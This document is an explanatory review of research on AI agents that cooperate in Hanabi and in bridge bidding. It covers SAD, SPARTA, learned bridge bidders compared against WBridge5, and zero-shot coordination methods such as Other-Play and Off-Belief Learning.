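Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a simple remedy known as SAD. During training, each player in effect chooses both a greedy move and a move that may be random. Only the second is played, but the partner sees both. If Ann's greedy move is a red hint but random exploration makes her discard, the game continues from the discard, and Ben's network also receives the red hint as input. After training, the random moves stop, so the greedy move is always the one played and the players need no extra channel.

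SAD's neural network has a memory and learns to extract useful information from the history of moves, instead of calculating a public belief. For two players, Hu and Foerster also trained the network to predict hidden features of the game, which helped two-player teams but lowered scores in larger ones. The best of 13 training runs averaged 24.08 with two players, 23.93 with three, 23.81 with four and 23.01 with five.

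The greedy move accounts for only part of this success. Across all 13 runs, adding it to an otherwise similar learner raised the average score from 21.18 to 22.06 with five players, but only from 23.83 to 23.87 with two. With three players it made no significant difference.

### Searching on top of an agreement

BAD and SAD settle their policies in training and then follow them. *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduced SPARTA, a method that also calculates during the game. It starts from a *blueprint*, a complete policy that all partners have agreed to follow, and looks for moves that improve on it.

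In the simplest version, only Ann searches, and everyone else keeps to the blueprint. She goes through every hand she might hold and rules it out if Ben, seeing it and following the blueprint, would have made a different last move. For each legal move, she then simulates the rest of the game many times, drawing her hand from those that remain and having everyone follow the blueprint. She chooses the move with the highest average score. Lerer and colleagues prove that this cannot lower the expected score except by a sampling error, whose upper limit halves each time the number of simulations quadruples.

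If Ben searches too, he can no longer use the blueprint to infer why Ann made her last move, because the move may have come from her own search. Lerer and colleagues found that results were poor when several players searched independently, each assuming that the others were following the blueprint. The players had the same program and blueprint, but they still went wrong because their models of each other were slightly out of date.

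To fix this, Ben must rerun Ann's search, with the same random numbers, for each hand he might hold. When Ann's turn comes again, she has to reproduce Ben's reasoning about hands she can see he does not have, because those possibilities affected his choice (Facebook AI, 2019). There can be nearly ten million hands to check, so the players agree on a limit beforehand and fall back on the blueprint when they would exceed it. With SmartBot's policy as the blueprint, a game took about two hours of processor time when one player searched and 90 hours when both did.

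The gains from search were large given that scores were already close to the maximum of 25. SmartBot's two-player average rose from 22.99 to 24.21 with one player searching and 24.46 with both. When the search started from SAD instead, the averages were 24.53 and 24.61.

SPARTA can also improve a hand-written code. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) lists higher scores for WTFWThat with SPARTA than for the learned policies at every team size of three or more. The table gives average self-play scores. SPARTA's two-player score is for search by both players, and its other scores with a learned blueprint are for search by one player.

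| Program | Two players | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTFWThat | 19.45 | 24.20 | 24.83 | 24.89 |
| BAD | 23.92 | – | – | – |
| SAD, best version | 24.08 | 23.93 | 23.81 | 23.01 |
| SPARTA with a learned blueprint | 24.61 | 24.61 | 24.49 | 23.91 |
| SPARTA with WTFWThat | – | 24.83 | 24.96 | 24.94 |

### What a self-play score measures

These scores show that programs can invent signals, or improve on given ones, well enough to solve most of Hanabi's communication problem when all the players share a policy. The average score can't rise much further. Some shuffles make 25 points impossible, and nobody knows the highest average a team could reach. A later search method, in *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021), averaged 24.62 with two players, within the margin of error of SPARTA's 24.61.

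It is harder to tell whether the programs had overtaken people. Facebook AI describes SPARTA as better than elite human players, based on the judgement of experienced players who evaluated it. Lerer and colleagues had no reliable statistics on human play, but experienced players told them that the best human pairs might achieve perfect scores in 60% to 70% of games, compared with 75.5% for SPARTA. With three players, the evidence favours people. A commenter on Chen's post reported that a team of three using a modified H-Group system had just about reached 90% perfect scores, compared with 74.5% for SPARTA with a learned blueprint. But the team had recorded only about 200 games, and it was playing for perfect scores while SPARTA was maximising its average score, so this comparison doesn't settle the question either.

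A self-play score also doesn't measure how understandable a player's hints are. In five-player games, WTFWThat averages 24.89 using hints that would mislead almost any newcomer, whereas SmartBot, whose conventions are closer to human ones, averages 20.25. Training a program only to score highly does not favor hints that a stranger could interpret.

All these methods also give each player an accurate model of the others, which Ben lacked with his new partner. BAD's players know the rule behind each move, and SAD's players learn together. Lerer and colleagues say SPARTA assumes perfect knowledge of the partners' policies, which they suggest is reasonable for robots in one factory or self-driving cars from one company. But a person cannot rerun a partner's search with the same random numbers. Facebook AI says search helped its programs cope with unexpected moves in informal tests, including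 moves by human partners, but it gives no scores for those games.

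## How good are machines at bridge bidding?

By the late 1990s, bridge programs could compete with experts at card play, but their bidding was much weaker. *Competitive Bridge Bidding with Deep Neural Networks* (Rong, Qin and An, 2019) reports that GIB, a program by Matt Ginsberg, finished 12th among 35 human experts in a 1998 contest that left out the auction. Programs that learned to bid have since beaten WBridge5, the standard computer opponent, by up to 1.24 IMPs per deal. Almost all of these results come from pairs of identical programs, so they measure how well a program bids with a copy of itself.

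### Why bidding is harder than card play

After the auction, one player from the side that won it becomes the declarer. The declarer's partner lays their cards face up and the declarer plays both hands, so the declarer has no partner to inform. A program in this role can sample many possible layouts of the two hidden hands and look for the card that works best across them. The defenders still have to cooperate, but they can also see the exposed hand, and everyone knows the contract.

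During the auction, each player sees only 13 cards, and a single call can have several effects. When South bid 2♣ over North's 1NT to ask about hearts and spades, the bid also gave East and West information about South's hand. It left less room for further bids, and it would have become the contract if everyone else had passed.

Nine bids lie between 1NT and 3NT. If the opponents pass, the partners can use or skip each one, so there are 2⁹ = 512 routes from 1NT to 3NT, and each could have a different meaning. If East bids 3♦ over 1NT, only 3♥ and 3♠ remain below 3NT, so there are four routes, not counting those that use a pass or a double.

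For decades, programs bid by following human-written rules. A player can hold about 6 × 10¹¹ different hands, and there are about 10⁴⁷ possible auctions, so no set of rules covers every case. Rules written for human players also leave a lot to judgement. Rong and colleagues quote a rule that players with a balanced hand should not bid over an opponent's 1NT unless they are "strong enough to double", but the rule doesn't define how strong that is.

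They also measured whose hidden cards matter most. When they fixed one player's hand and redealt the partner's cards, the standard deviation of the number of tricks the pair could take was usually more than 1.5. When they fixed both partners' hands and redealt only the opponents' cards, it was usually below 1. A bidder therefore gains most from learning about the partner's hand, which depends on understanding the partner's calls.

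### Searching on top of written rules

GIB could override its written rules with a method that Ginsberg called *Borel search*. Suppose GIB is South, with 10 points and four spades, and its partner has opened 1NT. It is considering Pass, 2♣ and 3NT. As Lockhart and colleagues describe the method, GIB then does the following:

1. It generates a set of complete deals that fit its own cards and the calls so far.
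2. For each candidate call and each deal, it uses the written rules to predict the rest of the auction, and works out the double-dummy result of the final contract.
3. It makes the call with the best results over all the deals.

Ginsberg reported two ways this goes wrong. In one, the written rules are slightly too cautious, so the search predicts that partner will bid too little and bids more to compensate. But partner is running the same search and also bids more, so the partnership bids too high. Lerer and colleagues found the same problem in Hanabi when several players searched independently and each assumed that the others were not searching.

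The second problem comes from gaps in the rules. Suppose the rules contain a foolish response to 7♦, a bid that hardly ever comes up. A program that only follows the rules will rarely use that response, but a program that searches will predict that its opponents will respond foolishly, and so it will bid 7♦ often. Real opponents will not respond that way, so the bid loses points. Ginsberg added measures to limit such failures.

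### Programs that learned to bid

Yeh and Lin (2016), in *Automatic Bridge Bidding Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to bid from raw cards, without a human bidding system. A 2018 paper of the same title by Yeh, Hsieh and Lin extended the method so that it could learn with or without human knowledge. But the program faced opponents who always passed, which made bidding a purely cooperative signalling problem and removed much of what makes a real auction difficult. The 2016 version also assumed auctions of at most five calls, while Rong and colleagues found that more than 83% of expert auctions were longer.

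Rong and colleagues removed these limits. They used about a million deals from expert tournaments to train two neural networks. One estimated the partner's cards from the auction, and the other used those estimates to choose a call. Both then improved through self-play. Over 10,000 deals, the full system beat a version without the card estimates by 1.09 IMPs per deal. It also beat WBridge5 by 0.25 IMPs per deal, but over only 64 deals, which Rong's team entered by hand.

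A bidder may not need a separate estimate of its partner's cards. Tian and colleagues found that training their network to predict the partner's cards made its bidding worse, and Lockhart and colleagues found no benefit. A network may learn what it needs to know about its partner's hand by learning which calls lead to good contracts.

In 2019, Qucheng Gong, Yu Jiang and Yuandong Tian reported that a program trained entirely through self-play, with no human games, had beaten WBridge5 by an average of 0.41 IMPs per deal over 64 deals, with a standard error of 0.27. The true average lies within two standard errors of the measured one about 95% of the time, and that range includes zero, so the program may have been no better than WBridge5.

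### Changing both partners' rules together

Joint policy search is Tian and colleagues' method for pairs that are stuck with a poor bidding system. It looks for changes that improve results only when both partners make them.

A small signalling game shows why partners sometimes have to change their strategies together. The sender has hand A or hand B, each with probability ½, and the receiver has to guess which. At first, the sender always sends signal 1 and the receiver always answers A, so they are right half the time. They would always be right if the sender sent signal 2 with hand B and the receiver answered B to signal 2. Neither change helps on its own, because the receiver still answers A if only the sender changes, and signal 2 is never sent if only the receiver changes.

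To value a set of changes, joint policy search adds up the following over every decision point where the rules change:

(chance of reaching the point under the new rules) × (value of the new move − value of the old move)

It calculates the two values as if both partners followed the old rules from then on. The sender's change contributes ½ × (0 − 0) = 0, because the old receiver would still answer A. The receiver's change contributes ½ × (1 − 0) = ½, because under the new rules the sender uses signal 2 half the time, always with hand B. The total of ½ equals the improvement from ½ to 1. If the chance of reaching each point were calculated under the old rules, the receiver's change would contribute 0, because the sender never used signal 2 under them.

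Decision points where nothing changes add nothing to the total, so the method doesn't have to recalculate the whole game for every proposal. Tian and colleagues prove that it never lowers the average score in purely cooperative games small enough to list in full. In one such game, the sender had to identify one of 32 messages with five yes-or-no signals. A standard method conveyed 85% of the messages on average, and joint policy search raised this to 100%.

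Bridge is too large to list in full, and it has opponents, so the proof does not apply. For bridge, Tian and colleagues used samples and searched over three consecutive turns: one partner's, an opponent's and the other partner's. They did this in only a small share of the practice games. To see whether the joint changes helped, they took a program trained by ordinary self-play, continued its training in three ways, and had each version play against ten other self-trained programs:

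| Further training | IMPs per deal against the ten programs |
|---|---|
| More ordinary self-play | +0.27 ± 0.13 |
| Search over one partner's calls | +0.37 ± 0.11 |
| Search over both partners' calls | +0.66 ± 0.11 |

The benefit came from evaluating the two partners' changes as a pair. Having both partners try random new calls at the same time did not produce it, and in a separate test this made the program worse.

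The best version gained 0.63 IMPs per deal against WBridge5 over 1,000 deals, with a standard error of 0.22. The program without joint search gained 0.29, with the same standard error. This difference is too small to show that joint search helped, so the test against ten programs is better evidence. In all these matches, each program partnered a copy of itself.

### Learning to bid with someone else's system

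Lockhart and colleagues asked instead whether a program can become a better bidder and still be a good partner for a player who keeps to an existing system. They used WBridge5 as a stand-in for a human partner, because its author, Yves Costel, designed it to bid in a human style.

They started with a million deals that WBridge5 had bid using Standard American Yellow Card, and trained a network to predict its calls. The network predicted 93.9% of calls correctly on new deals, but bid slightly worse than WBridge5.

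A new version of Borel search then improved the network. The search samples the hidden cards at random, and tends to keep the samples in which the players would have made the calls they actually made. It simulates the rest of the auction for up to four candidate calls, and then adjusts the network's probabilities as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(V / (t√R))

Here R is the number of simulations, V is a call's total score over them, and t, which was 300 during training, controls the size of the adjustment. If one call averages 55 points more than another over 30 simulations, the formula multiplies the odds in favour of the better call by about 2.7. A call that the network gives a very low probability therefore stays unlikely unless it scores much better. The network learns to imitate the adjusted choices, and the cycle repeats.

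Lockhart's team trained two agents this way, differing mainly in the partner that each search assumed. The *compatible* agent's search always assumed the original imitation of WBridge5. A call that this partner would misunderstand scored badly in the simulations, so the agent gained nothing by inventing a private meaning for it. The *partnership* agent's search assumed the agent's own latest version, so both partners could change together.

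Repeating the cycle also dealt with Ginsberg's two problems. When both partners became more aggressive, each new round of training accounted for that. The simulated opponents used the latest network, so they could learn to punish a bid like the reckless 7♦. When the researchers instead kept the imitation of WBridge5 as the opponent, the agents learned to beat the imitation but not WBridge5 itself.

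They then tested each agent in two ways over 10,000 deals. In the partner test, the agent replaced each of four WBridge5 players in turn, and the researchers added up the four gains. In the team test, two copies of the agent played against two copies of WBridge5, and then the pairs exchanged cards. Search during play was optional. The figures are IMPs per deal compared with WBridge5, with standard errors.

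| Agent | As WBridge5's partner | As a team of copies |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of WBridge5 | −0.12 ± 0.05 | −0.11 ± 0.04 |
| Compatible, network only | +0.28 ± 0.06 | +0.36 ± 0.05 |
| Compatible, with search during play | +0.48 ± 0.06 | +0.56 ± 0.05 |
| Partnership, network only | +0.11 ± 0.06 | +0.57 ± 0.05 |
| Partnership, with search during play | +0.12 ± 0.07 | +0.85 ± 0.05 |

Both tests put the agent in four seats per deal. If its gains in each seat added up, the two scores would be roughly equal, and for the compatible agent they nearly are. The partnership agent gains 0.85 when partnered with a copy of itself but only 0.12 with WBridge5, so most of its advantage depends on having a partner who bids as it does. Search during play added 0.28 to its team score and almost nothing to its partner score. The search used the agent's own policy to predict its partner's calls, and that policy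 was the wrong model for WBridge5.

The partnership agent still avoided the sharp drop in performance that many self-trained Hanabi agents showed with unfamiliar partners. It was at least about as good a partner for WBridge5 as a second copy of WBridge5 would have been. Lockhart and colleagues attribute this to the agent's human-like starting point and the small adjustments made from there, which kept it from moving to a very different bidding system.

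The compatible agent, using only the network, also bid with a human partner, an expert player who was one of the paper's authors. The expert bid 32 deals eight times each, once in every seat with the agent as partner and once in every seat with WBridge5 as partner. The opponents were always WBridge5. The order was random, so the expert did not know at the start of a deal which program was the partner. The expert was instructed to bid Standard American Yellow Card as if with an unfamiliar expert, and to ignore anything learned from earlier plays of the same deal.

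The player scored 0.97 IMPs per deal more with the agent as partner than with WBridge5, but the standard error was 0.76, so the true gain could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.5 to +2.5. If the agent were no better a partner than WBridge5, a result at least this good would come up about one time in ten. If the true gain were 0.28, as it was when WBridge5 was the partner, the trial would have needed around 1,850 deals to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The result also comes from one person, who had helped to write the paper and could not fully forget a deal between plays. It is encouraging, but it cannot establish that people in general would do better with this agent.

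The expert who reviewed the hands found that the agent kept to the agreed system and differed from WBridge5 only in judgement. It also preferred simple, direct auctions, which are less likely to go wrong if partners interpret a call slightly differently. This preference fits its training with a partner whose responses it could not change.

The method needs a large set of deals bid under one system. Lockhart and colleagues point out that it does not apply directly to a group of people with varied habits, or to less common conventions without such data.

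### Higher scores since 2020

Kita, Koyamada and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI*, got a higher score with a simpler method. Their network first learned from the same million deals, then practised against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. This approach, related to fictitious play, helps prevent cycles in which a new version beats the previous one but loses to an older one. The program beat WBridge5 by 1.24 IMPs per deal over 1,000 deals, with a standard error of 0.19.

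The project's code page, *brl* (sotetsuk), lists scores against WBridge5 for versions that lack some of these steps:

| Training | IMPs per deal |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | −0.56 |
| Practice only | −0.64 |
| Imitation, then ordinary self-play | +0.88 |
| Imitation, then practice against earlier versions | +1.24 |

The second line conflicts with Gong, Jiang and Tian's claim that a program can beat WBridge5 without first learning from examples. Kita and colleagues tried many settings and doubled the length of training, but they could not reproduce that result and do not know why. The 2020 program by Tian's team also beat WBridge5 without learning from examples, but Gong, Jiang and Tian are all among its authors, so it isn't an independent confirmation.

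*Bridge Bidding via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Belief Monte Carlo Search* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) returned to search during play. Its method trains a *belief network* to predict the other players' cards, whereas Lockhart's samples hidden cards at random and discards most of the samples. A second network then evaluates the candidate calls. The program beat WBridge5 by 0.98 IMPs per deal over 10,000 deals. It trained on a single machine, while Qiu and colleagues say earlier work used thousands of virtual machines.

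| Program | IMPs per deal against WBridge5 | Standard error | Deals | Learned from examples first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rong and colleagues | +0.25 | – | 64 | Yes |
| Gong, Jiang and Tian | +0.41 | 0.27 | 64 | No |
| Tian and colleagues | +0.63 | 0.22 | 1,000 | No |
| Lockhart and colleagues, partnership agent | +0.85 | 0.05 | 10,000 | Yes |
| Qiu and colleagues | +0.98 | – | 10,000 | Yes |
| Kita and colleagues | +1.24 | 0.19 | 1,000 | Yes |

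Most of these papers treat 0.1 IMPs per deal as a meaningful improvement, but only Lockhart's error bars in the table are small enough to detect a difference of that size. Kita and colleagues also let WBridge5 use its own bidding system, while Lockhart and colleagues made it use Standard American Yellow Card and used only the scoring table with the smallest bonuses and penalties. Similar networks trained to imitate the bidding on the same deals scored −0.11 in Lockhart's team test and −0.56 in Kita's. That gap is larger than the one between the two groups' best programs, so the order of the last three programs in the table is uncertain.

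### What a win over WBridge5 shows

Bridge players must tell their opponents what their calls mean, but in these tests WBridge5 received no explanations. If a pair with a learned bidding system used 2♦ to show long spades, WBridge5 would interpret the bid according to its own system and might misjudge the whole deal. The pair would then gain points that it could not legally gain in a tournament.

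Lockhart and colleagues checked whether their agents' gains came only from confusing the opponents' bidding. In about 20% of deals, one side made no bid whichever programs were playing, so confusion could not explain the other side's gains. On those deals, their best scores were still +0.37 when an agent partnered a copy of itself and +0.24 when it partnered WBridge5, so some of the improvement is real. But both agents had started from WBridge5's style, which makes the check less reassuring about programs that invented their systems from scratch. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their program was free to be creative while WBridge5 kept to human conventions.

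Double-dummy scoring gives the learned programs another advantage, because they trained for it and WBridge5 did not. Under this scoring, a pair is not penalized for revealing information in the auction. The distortion may be modest on average, since Rong and colleagues found that experts took exactly the double-dummy number of tricks in 55% of deals and came within one trick in more than 90%. Lockhart's expert also thought the scoring explained little, if any, of the compatible agent's gain.

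WBridge5 is also becoming dated as a benchmark. It won the 2018 World Computer Bridge Championship, but it beat Q-Plus Bridge only 159–155 in the semifinal, a margin no bigger than the lead it had carried over from an earlier stage. In 2019 it lost its semifinal 182–140 to Micro Bridge, which went on to win the final 120–35, according to the ACBL. Kita and colleagues themselves ask whether WBridge5 is still competitive enough to be the benchmark. Each championship entry is a team of four identical programs, so the event doesn't test how well a program plays with unfamiliar partners either.

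A score against WBridge5 also doesn't show how a program compares with human players. Tian and colleagues estimate that a top professional team beats an advanced amateur team by about 1.5 IMPs per deal. We would need to know how well WBridge5 bids against people before concluding from this that a program scoring +1.24 against it is close to professional level.

### NooK and the eight world champions

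In March 2022 the French company NukkAI announced that its program NooK had outperformed eight world champions at bridge. Brogan describes it in *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players* as a "white box" system, whose reasoning people can follow more easily than a neural network's.

The contest left out the auction. *Bridge to Explainable AI* reports that every deal came with its contract already fixed, and that NooK and the champions played the same 800 deals in sets of ten. They played as declarer, so each controlled two hands and had no partner to understand. According to Fortune (2022), NooK and the champions each played against other computer programs rather than each other, and the organisers compared their scores.

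NooK's success was an advance in card play with hidden information. But it involved no signals between partners, so it doesn't show whether a program can bid well.

### The position in late 2026

Robots now play bridge with people every day. Bridge Base Online (BBO), a large bridge site, adopted the robot GIB in 2005 and still uses it. It also offers Ben, a program by Lorand Dali that learned from hundreds of millions of deals that people played on the site. BBO's *GIB vs Ben vs Humans* compares the robots with human players by having the robots replay deals from past events. The page is undated, but its "November" results are probably from 2024. Scores are percentages, and 50% is average.

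In the largest event, with 17,549 players, the advanced version of GIB averaged 61.57% and came 2,129th. In a stronger field of 1,783, an improved version of Ben averaged 55.83% and came 407th, ahead of GIB. Both robots were clearly better than the average entrant. Their ranks may understate their skill, because each robot's average covered hundreds or thousands of deals, while a person could finish near the top by luck over only 12 or 16 deals.

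However, these figures do not isolate bidding, and BBO says GIB's advantage was most evident in events with card play only. GIB is also the usual partner and opponent in the site's premium games, so it benefited from partners that share its bidding system.

People who play a lot with robots adapt to them. Josh Rosenbluth won a three-day robot event with 2,066 players in February 2026, and called it "far different than playing with and against humans" in an interview (Jessy, 2026, *Josh Rosenbluth Wins the Spring 2026 NABC Robot Individual*). Adopting strategies that work specifically against robots let Rosenbluth compete there with world-class players who would win easily in ordinary bridge. This is one player's account, but it suggests that results with robots may be a poor guide to results with people.

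General methods have not replaced specialised training. In September 2026, Li, Schultz and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to write and improve search programs for many games (*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*). The model wrote both general search code meant to work in any game and code that gives advice for each game based on its rules. The researchers repeated the process five times and tested the resulting bridge programs, in pairs, against WBridge5.

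On average, the programs scored between 10% and 16% against WBridge5, where 50% would be an even match, and lost about 2,000 points per deal. The best result was still a loss of 439 points per deal, more than North and South would score for making 4♠. In one of the five runs, the advice rewarded bids in a suit without setting an upper limit, so the program kept bidding until it reached contracts for all thirteen tricks and lost more than 5,000 points per deal. Programs that used search beat those that followed the advice alone 60% to 73% of the time on average, but as in GIB, search could not make up for bad bidding rules.

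The experiment tested code that a language model had written, and the code had little knowledge of bridge built in. It does not show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would themselves bid, or how well they could train a specialised bidder.

A match against expert pairs, with full auctions and disclosed agreements, would be much more informative than another win over WBridge5. In 2024 Kita and colleagues knew of no program that consistently beat top human players at bridge, and none of the 2026 results above comes from such a match. Funbridge's *The Best Deals from the eBridge Cup* covers a 2026 event played with robots, but the event ranked experts against each other. As of December 2026, these results do not show whether the best programs could outbid expert pairs. They provide even less evidence on how well programs partner people, since only Lockhart's 32-deal test measured how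 a learned bidder affected a human partner's score.

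## Can training without human games prevent private conventions?

Lockhart and colleagues' compatible bridge agent avoided private meanings because it practised with an imitation of an existing player, but training that imitation required a million recorded deals. Hanabi researchers have looked for training methods that need no recorded games and still produce agents that can play with strangers. The best of these now nearly close the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in Hanabi. But they work less well in another card game, and most of the tests pair agents that learned by the same method.

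### Strong players that cannot play together

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) measured how well separately trained agents play together. They trained 12 two-player agents with SAD, the method that shows each player the partner's greedy move during practice. The agents used four slightly different network designs, with three training runs for each. Every agent then played 10,000 games with every other. The agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with each other.

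The researchers also recorded how agents responded to each hint. One agent used a hint of a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

Some of the damage was easy to avoid. When the SAD agents also had to predict whether their own cards were playable, their average cross-play score rose to 17.65. Hu and colleagues think this task encourages agents to rely on the literal content of hints. The average was still more than six points below their self-play score, but it would have been 21.09 without the worst of the 12 agents.

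### The lever game

A small game shows a problem with self-play. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. If they pull the same lever, both receive its reward. Otherwise, they get nothing. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other. The levers have no labels or positions that both players could use to tell the nine apart.

Self-play agents learn to pull one of the nine levers that pay 1.0, because the tenth pays only 0.9. But two agents from separate training runs pick the same lever only one time in nine, so they average 0.11. The tenth lever is the better choice for strangers, because it is the only one of its kind, so both can find it and be sure of 0.9. This would be true even if it paid only 0.2, which is still more than 0.11.

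Hu and colleagues had already tried other remedies in Hanabi, including training a population of agents together, but none produced high cross-play scores. The researchers later realised that all these methods would also fail in the lever game.

The 0.9 lever is a good choice only if the partner reasons the same way, which Hu and colleagues assume. They imagine several designers, such as rival makers of self-driving cars, who can agree on a training method but must train their agents separately. Cooperation at first meeting between agents trained this way is called *zero-shot coordination*. *Ad hoc teamwork* is the broader task of cooperating at first meeting with any unfamiliar partner, including a person.

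The two tasks can have opposite solutions. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out that an agent joining a population of self-play agents should pull one of the nine levers worth 1.0. It will average only 0.11, but it would score nothing with the 0.9 lever, because no self-play agent pulls it.

### Other-Play

*Other-Play* is Hu and colleagues' method for finding choices like the 0.9 lever. It uses the *symmetries* of a game, which are ways of swapping labels that leave the rules and the scores unchanged. In the lever game, these are all the ways of shuffling the nine equal levers. Self-play looks for the pair of policies π₁ and π₂ with the highest expected score J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximises:

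the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ

Here φ(π₂) is the partner's policy with its labels shuffled. If both policies are "pull lever 3", the pair scores 1 in self-play. After a random shuffle, the partner's lever 3 could be any of the nine, so the average score falls to 1/9. If both policies are "pull the 0.9 lever", the pair scores 0.9 after every shuffle. Across 30 training runs, Other-Play agents learned to pull the 0.9 lever and still scored 0.9 when paired with agents from other runs.

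Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable, so they can be relabelled in 5! = 120 ways. At the start of each practice game, each agent receives its own random relabelling. When Ann points out Ben's red card, Ben's network may receive both the hint and the red stack as "blue", so Ben can still tell whether the team needs the hinted colour. But he can't learn the convention BAD's players did, that "red" means "play your newest card", because Ann's "red" may reach him as a different colour in each game.

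| Training | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-Play raised cross-play scores with almost no drop in self-play scores. In a small trial, people also scored higher with an Other-Play agent than with a self-play agent.

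### What relabelling leaves in place

Other-Play discourages a convention only if swapping labels turns it into a different one. One of the SAD agents trained with Other-Play used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". That rule stays the same however the colours are shuffled, so the agent could use it throughout training. This agent became the worst partner for the group's best agent. Other-Play would also fail to discourage O'Dwyer's code, in which a colour hint means an even count and a rank hint an odd one, for the same reason.

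No symmetry of Hanabi swaps colours with ranks, because ranks have an order and colours do not. Other-Play therefore doesn't determine whether agents use rank hints or colour hints to mean "play this". In *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), Other-Play agents consistently settled on rank hints, but rewarding colour hints early in training produced an agent that used colour hints in much the same way. The ordinary Other-Play agents averaged 22.81 when paired with each other but only 4.05 with the colour agent.

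Network size also affects how many conventions remain. In the 2020 test, SAD agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly after training with Other-Play, while agents with larger networks differed in more ways.

Other-Play also needs somebody to list the symmetries beforehand. This is easy in Hanabi but may be impractical in a more complicated game.

### Off-Belief Learning

Other-Play changes the partner that an agent practises with. *Off-Belief Learning* changes how the agent interprets its partner's past moves. It starts from a fixed policy, π₀, which usually picks moves at random, and trains a new policy, π₁. Suppose it is Ben's turn:

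1. Ben considers every situation that fits what he has seen, and works out how likely each one is as if π₀ had made all the moves so far.
2. For each move he could make, he estimates the final score in those situations if everyone follows π₁ from then on.
3. He learns to prefer the moves with the highest average score.

In symbols, if *h* is everything Ben has seen and *s* is a possible situation, the value of move *a* is:

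Q(a | h) = sum over s of P(s | h, π₀) × [immediate reward + expected later score under π₁]

The new policy then chooses each move with probability proportional to exp(Q(a | h) / T), where T controls how random the choice is. When T is close to zero, the agent nearly always picks the best move.

Suppose Ann gives her red hint. A random player would be just as likely to give it whether Ben's red card was playable or not, so Ben learns only that the card is red. His probability that it is a playable 1 stays at three in ten, and he doesn't play it. Ann follows π₁ too, so she has learned in training how Ben will respond. If she wants him to play the card, she has to give him enough literal information to play it safely.

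Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a lamp, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and receive 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and receive half a point.

Self-play agents use the lamp, but half learn that "on" means cat and half that it means dog. They therefore score either 10 or −10 with agents from other runs. With Off-Belief Learning, Bob ignores the lamp and would take the half point if Alice used it, so she removes the barrier instead, and every pairing scores 10 − 5 = 5.

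Alice will remove the barrier only if she trusts Bob to use what he sees. In an older approach, called cognitive hierarchies, each agent learns the best reply to a simpler player. The first-level agent assumes that its partner has acted at random and will continue to. Alice therefore expects Bob to guess at random even if he sees the pet, so she ends the game for 1 point.

### Why separate training runs reach the same policy

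Hu and colleagues prove that for any π₀ and any T above zero, there is exactly one π₁. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. On the last turn, the value of a move depends only on the player's belief about the hidden cards, and π₀ determines that belief, so only one policy is possible. On the turn before, the value of a move depends on π₀ and the last-turn policy, so again only one policy is possible. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn.

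The argument fails in self-play because beliefs depend on the policies the agents are still learning, so there can be many solutions, such as the *n*! conventions of the signalling game.

A policy that uses only literal information misses some useful inferences. To recover them, Hu and colleagues repeat the process, using each level's policy as the π₀ of the next. A level-2 player assumes that past moves came from a level-1 player, who shares useful facts and avoids bad moves. If Ann passes up an apparently good move, a level-2 Ben can infer that she sees a problem with it. This process brings conventions back, but they develop from the same starting point in every training run.

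They trained five agents at each level for two-player Hanabi. The rank and colour agents in the table are the two Other-Play agents with different conventions.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With the rank agent | With the colour agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 |
| Off-Belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| Off-Belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
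| Off-Belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 |
| Off-Belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |

The level-1 agents lost about three points in self-play by avoiding conventions. They knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. By level 4 the self-play loss had almost disappeared, and cross-play scores were two points higher than with Other-Play. With the rank agent, however, the average score peaked at level 2 and then fell.

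A unique policy can still be a bad one, and Off-Belief Learning would find a bad one in the lever game, where neither player sees the other's move. The method requires players to move in turn, so suppose that one pulls first and the other pulls without looking. The second player assumes that the first pulled a lever at random, so it expects an average of 0.1 from each lever that pays 1.0 and 0.09 from the odd one. With T close to zero, the second player picks at random among the nine better levers, the first does the same, and they average 0.11. Off-Belief Learning helps in Hanabi because moves there reveal facts that any partner can use.

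### Making practice more random

A simpler change worked at least as well in Hanabi. Many learning programs receive a small bonus for keeping their choices random, so that they don't settle on a poor move too early. The bonus is a coefficient, α, multiplied by the *entropy* of the choice, which is highest when all moves are equally likely. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025), Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues found that agents trained separately with a much larger bonus than usual become compatible.

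One of their examples shows why. Two players each choose option 1, 2 or 3. They score 2 if both choose 1 or both choose 2, and −2 if one chooses 1 and the other 2. If either chooses 3, they score 1. Self-play agents settle on 1 or on 2, but average 0 when they are paired with agents from other runs.

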